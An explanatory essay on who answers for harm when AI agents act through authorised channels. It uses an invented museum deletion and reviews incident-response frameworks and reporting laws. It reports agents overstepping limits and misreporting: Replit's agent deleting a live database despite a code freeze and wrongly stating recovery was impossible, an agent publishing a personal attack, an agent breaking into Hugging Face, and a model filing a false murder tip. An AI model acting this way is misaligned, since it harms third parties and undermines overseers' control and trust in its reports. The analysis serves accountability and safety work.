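# Accountability when no responsible party can be identified after an incident

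## What is asked after an incident, and four ways the answer can be missing

Organisations that run computer systems usually have a procedure for handling incidents, a term that covers near misses as well as actual harm. Staff stop the damage, restore what they can, and then try to establish what caused the incident and who should answer for it. Incident response is the whole of this work, from preparing for incidents to learning from them. AI systems that act on their own make the review afterwards harder. They can do harm when nobody has broken in, nothing has malfunctioned and no person chose the harmful act. Reviewers may then report that they can find no responsible party, which can mean several quite different things.

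In an invented case, a museum keeps its digital archive with a cloud storage company. It hires a records firm to tidy the archive, and the firm uses an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment account. The museum gives the agent a login with permission to move and delete files, and the museum's collections manager asks for storage costs to be cut by a fifth. The agent deletes a large folder whose name ends in "copy" and which nobody has opened for three years. The folder held a local history society's scans of parish registers, which the museum had agreed to store. The paper originals had been lost in a flood, and no other scans exist.

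*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines a principal as the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Here the principal is the museum. The records firm is the operator, because it configures and runs the agent, and the company that built the underlying AI model is the developer. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. The history society, which suffers the loss, fills none of them. The login is an authorised channel, meaning a route of action that the system had permission to use. Approved tools and public web forms are other examples.

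The agent had permission to delete files, but no one ordered it to delete these ones. The manager set the goal and the agent selected the folder. An agent can make such choices because it runs in a loop, which Reid and colleagues describe as planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a milder real case, in which an agent with remote access to a user's machine made unintended changes and left the computer unusable.

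### The phases of incident response

The earlier edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to incident response described the work as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), moves preparation into everyday risk management and treats only detecting, responding and recovering as the incident response itself. It also feeds lessons back at every stage, because incidents used to be rare and over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before using the lessons.

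At the museum, someone notices that the folder is gone, the firm suspends the agent's login, and a technician looks for a backup. They can do all of this without knowing who was responsible. The difficulty begins when incident handlers look for root causes, which Nelson and colleagues also make their duty. A root cause is the underlying cause whose removal is supposed to prevent the incident from recurring, and once people find one, they tend to look for someone responsible for it.

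### Four questions

Reviews often run together four questions that can have four different answers.

To establish what happened, the museum needs a record of which login deleted the folder, when, and after which earlier steps. Identifying which agent and which step produced an outcome is called causal attribution. It depends on whether the firm kept what Reid and colleagues call a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations.

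The question of why it happened rarely has such a short answer. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, surrounding code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors in the agent's handling of the case. The museum's incident has all three. The agent's instructions may have presented disuse as a sign that files were worthless, the login gave it more access than a tidying job needed, the folder had a misleading name, and the agent inferred from that name that another copy existed. Each is a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together made the incident possible or worse. Sometimes none of them can be singled out as the root cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained that several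 changes which "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination.

A list of causes does not settle who must answer for the incident. A folder name can be a cause, but only people and organisations can give an explanation. The museum's director may have to explain a deletion they had never heard of, simply because that duty comes with the position.

Who pays for or repairs the damage is another question. The society may want money, or help searching other collections for photographs of the registers, and an insurer that had no part in the events could provide either.

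### Accountability, causation, blame and liability

Accountability, properly speaking, concerns the question of who must answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and defined it narrowly for the study of European Union institutions. He described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum may question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist.

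Scholars disagree about the last element, and some regard explanation and debate as enough. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because an actor who cannot face any is only supplying information. The consequences may be informal, such as damaging publicity. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. If the records firm published the agent's complete trace on its website and then declined all questions, nobody would have been accountable for what happened, even though everyone would know about it.

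Nothing in the definition presupposes guilt, either. Forums often judge an actor's conduct favourably, as Bovens points out. The collections manager can appear before the museum's trustees, explain the instruction to cut costs and leave with their approval. That is accountability working, and it separates the idea from its neighbours:

- Causation concerns which events and conditions made a difference to the outcome. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, treat picking out the relevant causes as a first step towards establishing liability, and in their experiments they examine judgements of causality and of blame as distinct things.
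- Blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which includes a case of an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at the request of someone else, divides the subject in two: psychology studies how people do assign blame, and philosophy how they should.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. It often follows from fault, but the law can impose it without any, and lawyers then speak of strict liability.

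The AI agent fits poorly into this scheme. It was plainly one of the causes, and it can generate text that reads like an explanation. But under current American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate anybody. Some people blame it anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to act as jurors and divide legal fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. About 36% assigned part of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told all participants that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. The AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is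 calculated.

That range is wide, and people who read short scenarios online may judge differently from a jury that has sat through a trial. The direction of the result is still worrying for the history society, because when the agent is no longer a candidate for blame, people can shift some of its blame to whoever is left, including the party that lost its records, without any new evidence about what that party did.

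### Four situations in which nobody seems responsible

Small changes to the museum's case produce four situations, and each leaves a different question unanswered.

Suppose first that the storage company accepts deletion requests through a public web form, and that an unidentified agent submits one from a throwaway account. Some person or organisation is behind the agent, but the museum cannot establish which, so it lacks principal attribution. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to evidence being split between parties. The victim sees the harmful actions, the company that hosts the AI model sees the customer account and the calls to the model, and neither can connect the two alone. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but learned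 where it came from only when its investigation converged with OpenAI's own. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers pose the same problem and that investigators can solve individual cases with existing methods, but they worry about the number of cases.

A party can also be out of reach even when people know it exists or know its name. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, describes rejecting code from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on Shambaugh. Days later its operator came forward, described the set-up, and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand, but stayed anonymous. By Bovens's test, the operator gave an explanation but was not held accountable, because nobody could compel answers or impose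 consequences.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, take the same episode as evidence for the stronger thesis that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They looked for 20 conditions of this kind and detected 17. By "effort" they mean effort within an arrangement that stays as it is. A rule requiring anyone who runs such an agent to register a name would change the arrangement and make accountability achievable.

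In the museum's case, the party at fault could be out of reach for a more ordinary reason. Suppose the records firm admits that it configured the agent carelessly, and then goes bankrupt. The society knows what happened, why, and who was at fault, but it gets no money from the firm. How much this matters depends on whether the law makes other parties at fault cover the firm's share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues imagine an injury worth $100,000, with the victim 1% at fault, a rich defendant also at 1% and a much poorer one at 98%. Suppose the poorer defendant has nothing at all. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $1,000. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the whole award from any defendant at fault, the rich defendant must pay $99,000 on the same findings of fault. The obvious objection to this rule is that the rich defendant pays 99 times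 its share.

In another version of the case, three organisations each contribute to the loss. The museum's agent adds "copy" to the name of any folder that contains scans. The records firm's agent moves folders with that word in their names to the lowest storage priority. The storage company's agent deletes low-priority folders that nobody has opened for three years. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they cause the registers to be deleted. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives an example from commerce, in which one seller's agent raises a price by a dollar, a rival's agent independently does the same, and both keep raising their prices. Customers pay more,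 even if neither seller asked for collusion.

Bovens calls the human form of this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens argues that the proportional approach is the fairest, but it gives little to a victim when every contribution is small and blameless. Holding the organisation to account avoids the search for individuals. This works well within one organisation, but it helps much less in the museum's case, where the contributions come from three organisations with no common head.

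Finally, everyone may be known, solvent and willing to talk, yet nobody may be at fault. The firm tested the agent, limited it to long-unused folders and had it send 60 days' notice. The notice went to the address the society had supplied, but the volunteer who checked it had fallen ill. The society had named the folder "copy" because scans are copies of paper. A forum can get full answers about what happened and why, and it can require the museum and the firm to account for themselves. But it cannot find anyone to blame, so the society gets nothing under any law that makes payment depend on negligence. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in harms like this, where someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

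People can often dispute whether a real incident belongs here, because judging that "nobody was at fault" requires a standard of care, and standards for running agents are new. A strict reviewer could say that a firm was already careless if it let an agent delete files permanently, with no recovery period. The operator in Shambaugh's case may well have been truthful about not ordering the attack, but when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator had been replying "you respond, dont ask me".

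## What incident-response frameworks require

If the museum follows published guidance after losing the parish registers, it will look for a cause, but hardly any of that guidance calls for finding a culprit. People who describe incident response as a search for both assume that investigators can find a cause, that there is only one, and that it leads to a person. Most official texts rely on the first assumption, a few refer to a single cause, and none requires that the cause lead to a person.

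### Root cause analysis and where it stops

Root cause analysis is a family of methods for working back from an incident to conditions that someone can change. The simplest is the "five whys", which the carmaker Toyota made famous. The analyst asks why the incident happened, asks why again about the answer, and goes on until an answer looks worth fixing. Five is only a rule of thumb. For the museum, the chain might run like this:

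1. Why did the society lose its scans? The agent deleted the folder that held them.
2. Why did the agent delete it? The folder's name ended in "copy", nobody had opened it for three years, and the agent inferred that another copy existed.
3. Why was a wrong inference enough to destroy the scans? The login let the agent delete files permanently without anyone's approval.
4. Why did the login allow that? The museum gave the agent the kind of account it had always given to human archivists, who asked before deleting anything.
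5. Why had nobody changed the account to suit an AI agent? Reviewing contractors' accounts was not part of anyone's job.

The remedy depends on where the analyst stops. An analyst who stops at the agent's inference will rewrite the agent's instructions. Stopping at the login will lead to a recovery period for deleted files, and reaching the end of the list will lead to somebody being given the job of reviewing accounts. The analyst can also go further. Perhaps the trustees cut the post of IT manager because the city had cut the museum's grant. The chain can also branch. After the second answer, the analyst could have asked why the folder had such a misleading name, which leads to the history society, the victim of the incident.

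Removing any one of these conditions would probably have saved the registers, so the definition of a root cause doesn't determine where the analysis should stop. O'Reilly's *Incident Analysis (RS.AN)*, a book chapter on security investigations, recommends considering technical and non-technical factors and cross-checking the findings. That helps to establish that each answer is true, but all five answers here are true, so it doesn't determine the stopping point either. In practice, analysts tend to stop at something their own organisation can fix. This is sensible if the aim is prevention, but it means that the museum and the records firm can each analyse the incident honestly and arrive at different root causes. Anyone who then treats the root cause as proof of responsibility is assigning blame based on where the analyst stopped.

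### Security guidance from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put less emphasis on identifying attackers over time. Route Fifty's *New, stealthy threats change best responses to cyberattack* (2012) reported that a draft of NIST's 2012 guide had shifted the focus from identifying the attacker to identifying the attacking host, the computer from which an attack comes. The final version, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, warned that even tracing the host can be "time-consuming and futile" and can distract the team from limiting the damage.

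The 2012 guide was firmer about causes. Handlers were to determine the cause of each incident accurately so that they could contain it fully and fix the weaknesses behind it. But NIST accepted that a team will occasionally fail to find the full cause, and advised it to seek help. The guide's nine questions for a "lessons learned" meeting include one about how well staff and management dealt with the incident, but none about who caused it.

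The current edition, by Nelson and colleagues, contains the wording that best fits the popular picture. Its high-priority item RS.AN-03 calls for analysis to establish what took place and "the root cause of the incident". The recommendations under that item are looser. Analysts should look for "underlying or systemic root causes", in the plural, and try to determine which vulnerabilities, threats and threat actors were involved. An investigation that tries but fails to identify an attacker has therefore still followed the guide.

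Failing to find a cause is a bigger problem, because Nelson and colleagues also recommend that organisations remedy an incident's root causes before returning restored systems to use. Read literally, this would keep the museum's agent out of use until somebody could explain the deletion. A reasonable reader would probably accept a cruder fix, such as removing the agent's permission to delete, which works whatever the cause.

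The assumption of wrongdoing is stronger in the guide's definition of an incident. The definition comes from a 2014 US law and covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", as well as actual or threatened violations of law, security policy or rules on acceptable use. All seven examples that follow it involve an attacker. The museum's agent had authority to delete files, so unless the deletion broke a policy, the museum could conclude that no incident had occurred.

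Nelson and colleagues hold an organisation's leadership accountable for cybersecurity risk, regardless of who or what set off a particular incident. They also suggest appointing an incident lead to run the response. Their guide is voluntary for private organisations.

ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard for managing information security incidents, divides incident management into five phases, ending with learning lessons. Its companion ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of security controls, recommends analysing each incident afterwards to identify the root cause. A separate control covers collecting evidence for disciplinary and legal action. An organisation can therefore complete the lessons phase even if it has not identified anyone to discipline.

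### Reporting laws for cybersecurity

Incident-reporting laws matter more than voluntary guidance because regulators can punish companies that leave questions unanswered. Two European Union laws differ considerably in what they require companies to report about an incident's cause.

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services such as energy, transport and cloud computing. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The final report must give the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident, but it doesn't have to name an attacker. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability, which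 gives the company less reason to keep quiet.

DORA, the EU regulation on the digital resilience of banks, insurers and other financial firms, has the strictest requirements for finding a cause. Firms must have procedures to identify, document and address root causes, and they must submit a final report on a major incident once the root cause analysis is complete. More detailed rules set the deadline for that report at one month after the latest intermediate report, and a firm that will miss the deadline must explain the delay. The reporting form groups root causes into malicious actions, process failure, system failure, human error and external events, and a firm can select more than one.

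These categories don't require a name either. A firm can select "human error" without saying whose error it was. But an AI agent's mistake can be hard to classify. Suppose a bank's agent uses valid permissions to close accounts that it has wrongly classed as dormant. Nobody attacked the bank, no software broke and no employee made the decision. The bank would probably have to choose "process failure", which fits almost any incident that better procedures could have prevented.

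DORA and NIS2 both make the organisation responsible for the incident report and give its management separate duties. DORA gives the management body ultimate responsibility for the organisation's technology risk. NIS2 requires managers to approve and oversee security measures, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaches those duties. Neither law requires a regulator to show that a manager caused the incident.

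### Reporting laws for AI

The EU's AI Act has its own reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider is, roughly, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system) learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

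This causal link connects the system to the harm, and a provider can establish it without knowing the root cause, or why the system behaved as it did. The investigation that follows the report addresses that question and must include a risk assessment and corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of "the causes of the incident", a phrase that allows for more than one cause. There doesn't have to be a defect, because the Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces, covers any "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms.

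The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists clear accountability for providers, and to some extent for users, among the aims of reporting, although Article 73 contains no duty to identify a culprit. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, with the authority that receives the report as the forum. Deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duties.

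The rule probably has little to apply to for now. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will stay outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly.

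Other EU reporting rules will often take precedence over Article 73 of the AI Act. If a provider of a system for uses such as credit must already file equivalent reports under another EU law, it has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing lists DORA and NIS2 among these other laws. A bank with a faulty credit system may therefore have to complete a root cause analysis under DORA, rather than establish only a likely causal link under the AI Act.

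Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, come under different rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues criticised the third draft for requiring a "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis" without explaining how to conduct one or what information to use. The final version, from July 2025, is more specific and calls for the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards.

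That wording keeps the term "root cause" but describes a list of contributing factors. In some cases the inputs may point to a user who set out to cause harm, but the commitment doesn't include identifying that user. Developers don't need a finished explanation at the start. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes intermediate reports every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

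California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but not to identify their cause. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report to the Office must include the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

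Some events must be reported even if no person did anything wrong. One is a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can file a complete report on time without knowing why its model behaved this way, so the state may learn that something alarming happened but get no explanation.

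| Text | Cause required? | Culprit required? | Who answers for the response or report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2012 edition | Yes, but the team may fail to find it | No; tracing even the attacking computer has low priority | The organisation |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2025 edition | Yes: "root cause" in the main item, "root causes" in the advice | No; analysts should attempt to determine threat actors | The organisation's leadership |
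| ISO/IEC 27035 | Yes, through its companion ISO/IEC 27002 | No | The organisation |
| NIS2 | A likely root cause or type of threat | No; only whether the company suspects a malicious act | The company, with duties for its managers |
| DORA | Yes, a completed root cause analysis | No | The financial firm and its management body |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A likely causal link for the report; causes are for the investigation | No | The provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
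| General-Purpose AI Code | Yes, including contributing factors | No | The developer that signed |
| SB 53 | No | No | The developer |

### How far the texts support each assumption

The assumption that investigators can find a cause has the most support. DORA and the NIST advice to remedy root causes before putting systems back into use both depend on it. Other texts accept a likely cause when investigators can't establish a definite one. This difference will matter more with AI. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft contrasts them with traditional ones, in which responders trace a known path through the code, find the defect, patch it and show that the same input no longer produces the bad output. An AI model may respond differently to the same prompt the next time, so a clean repeat proves much less. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each fix, with testing under varied conditions,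 and a process that can continue while the cause remains uncertain.

The frameworks offer little support for the idea that an incident has a single cause, and much of that support comes from singular wording, which is weak evidence. RS.AN-03 and NIS2 refer to "the root cause", but the NIST advice, DORA and Article 73 all use plurals. The singular can still influence people who fill in a form with one box for the root cause, and it suits AI incidents badly. Microsoft describes their root cause as "often multi-dimensional", because training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and retrieved documents can interact, and an investigation may narrow down the factors without isolating one defect. Safety researchers make a more general case against single causes, based on accidents that didn't involve AI.

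The texts give an organisation the duty to answer before anything has happened, and none of them supports the assumption that a cause must lead to a person. The duty applies even when nobody is at fault, but only to the organisations each law covers. The museum would probably not have to report under any of these laws, because NIS2 does not list museums among its sectors, tidying an archive is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and SB 53 covers only developers of the most powerful models.

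### How the search for a culprit enters

If the frameworks don't require a culprit, the expectation of one must come from how people use the findings, including people inside the organisation. Nelson and colleagues advise telling the human resources department about malicious insiders and consulting lawyers when an incident could lead to a suspect's prosecution, which is reasonable when an employee has stolen data. Managers also read incident reports when nobody has behaved badly, and they may have a contract to renew or a job to review. They can act more easily on "The collections manager asked for cuts without checking what the agent could delete" than on a list of five conditions. Microsoft also recommends putting one person clearly in command during an incident, and colleagues can easily come to see that person as responsible for the harm as well as the response.

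Insurance adds a financial reason to find out who was responsible. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which is called subrogation. The museum might be content once its insurer has paid, but the insurer would still want to know whether the records firm had been careless. Under some policies, whether the insurer pays at all can also depend on who carried out the attack. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks and to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was behind one.

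The expectation that there is a responsible party is hardest to avoid in litigation, because a claimant has to sue somebody. A negligence claim needs a careless defendant, and a product liability claim needs a defendant even when it doesn't require carelessness. Incident records then become evidence, whatever their original purpose. NIST's 2012 guide recommended a formal chronology for legal reasons and a monetary estimate of the damage, which prosecutors might later use. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants a report by the security firm Mandiant on the bank's 2019 data breach.

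An organisation that expects this has a reason to write down less, or to end its analysis at a cause that would help it in court. In the museum's case, the society's lawyer would want the five whys to end at the login the museum issued. The museum's lawyer would prefer to end at the agent's inference, which points towards the records firm, and the firm's lawyer would ask who named the folder "copy".

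## Harm done through authorised channels

The museum's review starts from the agent's valid login. The login shows that the agent was authorised, but "authorised" can mean at least four things, and the deletion was authorised in only one of those senses.

### Permitted, approved, intended and appropriate

- A technically permitted action is one that the system lets through, because the login has the necessary access or because the channel is open to anyone.
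- An approved action is one that somebody with the right to decide agreed to in advance. Agreeing to the wider task doesn't count.
- An intended action is one that the principal wanted, or would have recognised as part of what it had asked for.
- An appropriate action is a reasonable one given what people could have known at the time, counting its effects on outsiders as well as on the principal.

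The deletion of the parish registers was permitted, but nobody approved it. The museum wanted cheaper storage and did not want to destroy another organisation's only records. One email to the history society would have shown that no other copy existed.

Suppose instead that the agent had sent the collections manager a list of 400 folders, and the manager had clicked "approve all" without reading it. The deletion would have been approved, but still not intended. If the manager had read the list and decided the registers weren't worth the storage fee, the deletion would have been intended too. It would still have been inappropriate, because the museum had agreed to keep the registers.

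*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a SiliconANGLE commentary on the security industry, gives the example of a business agent with a valid identity, approved access to a customer database and permission to send email. The agent sends sensitive customer records to the wrong person. No security breach has occurred, but nobody wanted the result. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, did not have permission when it broke through barriers at Hugging Face. The two kinds of case are easy to confuse, and the commentary describes the Hugging Face break-in first as unauthorised and later as "authorized but inappropriate".

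Security tools mostly check permission because it is the easiest of the four to check. An access control system checks the requester, the action and the file or service involved against a list of rules, then allows or blocks the request before the action happens. It doesn't need the reason for the request.

Approval is harder because a person has to be available. Reid and colleagues note that the software around an AI model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until someone agrees. Each checkpoint takes time, and people who see hundreds of them stop reading them. Intention is harder still. The museum asked for costs to be cut by a fifth and did not mention any folder. Whether the deletion was appropriate depended on a flood that had destroyed some paper years earlier, and the storage system had no record of that flood.

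Some tools also check for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new country or a sudden mass deletion. This helps catch a thief with a stolen password, but it works less well for an agent whose job is to delete files, because a harmful deletion looks much like its useful ones.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon and some of its employees have given conflicting explanations of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire's summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the services and settings in which the software ran. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention,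 and called the result foreseeable.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

The 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's anonymous sources. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and did not dispute the figure in its rebuttal. It said the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, while computing, storage and databases kept working. GeekWire places that region in mainland China. Headlines about a 13-hour AWS outage therefore made the incident sound much bigger than it was, but "brief" is a poor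 description of an interruption that may have lasted 13 hours.

The newspaper also reported a second incident, which The Decoder says involved another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place, but elsewhere in Amazon.

At the detection stage, an incident team looks for signs of an attack and for services that have stopped working. Outage alarms work whatever the cause, but attack alarms probably had nothing to detect, because the agent was Amazon's own and its access was valid. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes the agent's action as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, the standard AWS tool for building environments from templates, and engineers routinely delete and rebuild environments this way. Amazon's statement doesn't explain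 how staff noticed the outage, but it says that no customer asked about it, so the alarm presumably came from inside the company.

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) cites people familiar with the incident, who said that Kiro normally needed approval from two people before deploying changes. This time it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error had given it broader access than intended. An analysis could therefore attribute the outage to either the access or the agent's choice, because the agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower access, and the broader access would have done no harm if the agent had chosen a smaller repair.

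The two accounts are compatible on what happened but differ over which condition to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person or another tool could have done the same damage with the same access, but this is little evidence of how likely that was. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, and an engineer has to decide to delete one. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers choose deletion when they face similar problems, which its statement doesn't do. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a reason to prefer the explanation about access. The employees were anonymous, so nobody outside the newspaper can question them.

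"User error" could refer to whoever configured the role (the set of permissions attached to an identity) or to the engineer who started Kiro while holding that role. The engineer may not have known the role was too broad, and whoever configured it may not have expected an agent to use it.

Containment normally means cutting off an attacker's access and removing whatever the attacker left behind, but this incident had no attacker. Suspending the agent could have prevented further changes. The deletion was already complete, however, and the remaining task was to restore the service.

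Repairing the damage can be harder after an agent's mistake than after an intrusion, because a team can usually treat everything an intruder did as unwanted. SiliconANGLE gives the hypothetical example of an agent that changes a customer's record, alters what the customer is entitled to, triggers a payment and sends a message. Some of those steps may be correct. Restoring yesterday's backup would undo them along with the mistakes, and it wouldn't recall the message. Someone who knows the business has to review the actions and decide which to keep.

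Amazon's review, through a process it calls Correction of Error, led to a useful change but didn't settle the dispute. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This would reduce the risk under either account. It also makes "coincidence" a little harder to accept, since a second person judges whether the access is wise as well as whether the settings allow it. Still, a colleague who approves an engineer's access hasn't necessarily approved what an agent later does with it.

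An internal Amazon document about a later series of outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor (Fortune, 2026). According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about the document. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI, so the edit may have corrected a mistake. But if incident records omit an agent's involvement whenever reviewers decide it wasn't the cause, nobody can later count those cases or check whether the reviewers were right.

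### The Replit deletion and the Philadelphia tip

At Amazon, a safeguard that required approval seems not to have applied because of how someone had set up the access. In a July 2025 case, the user had expressly withheld approval. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change. It was also under instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

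The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. The database did not enforce it, so the deletion remained technically permitted. An agent can also lose such an instruction. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who told an email agent to suggest deletions but not carry any out. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

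After the deletion, Replit's agent produced text calling it a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and stating that the agent had "panicked". This text is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The agent's output was also unreliable about recovery. Fortune (2025) reports that the output stated that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually.

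Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible and offered Lemkin a refund. The company made the separation of development and live databases automatic, improved its recovery system and built a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes replaced a written request with barriers that work even if the model does not follow the request.

The false tip in Philadelphia involved no such breach of instructions. In a test by the AI developer Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On the night of 18 July 2026 the model submitted a form, claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description" near the scene. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact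 fields blank.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip form was open to anyone, as a tip line has to be. Neither the instructions nor the website prevented the model from submitting the false tip, although no one at Anthropic had approved it and the police plainly did not want invented evidence.

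Neither organisation noticed at the time. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, for reasons officials have not explained, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and stopped the automated test. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. The police could have found the tip in their own records, but they had no reason to look, because a false tip from an AI model arrives the same way as a false tip from a person.

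Officials used the word "unauthorised" in different ways. The Philadelphia police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the White House described the incidents Anthropic had disclosed as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both can be correct, because the police were describing access to their own computers in one case, while the White House was describing the use of many organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much clearer breaches among those incidents, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server.

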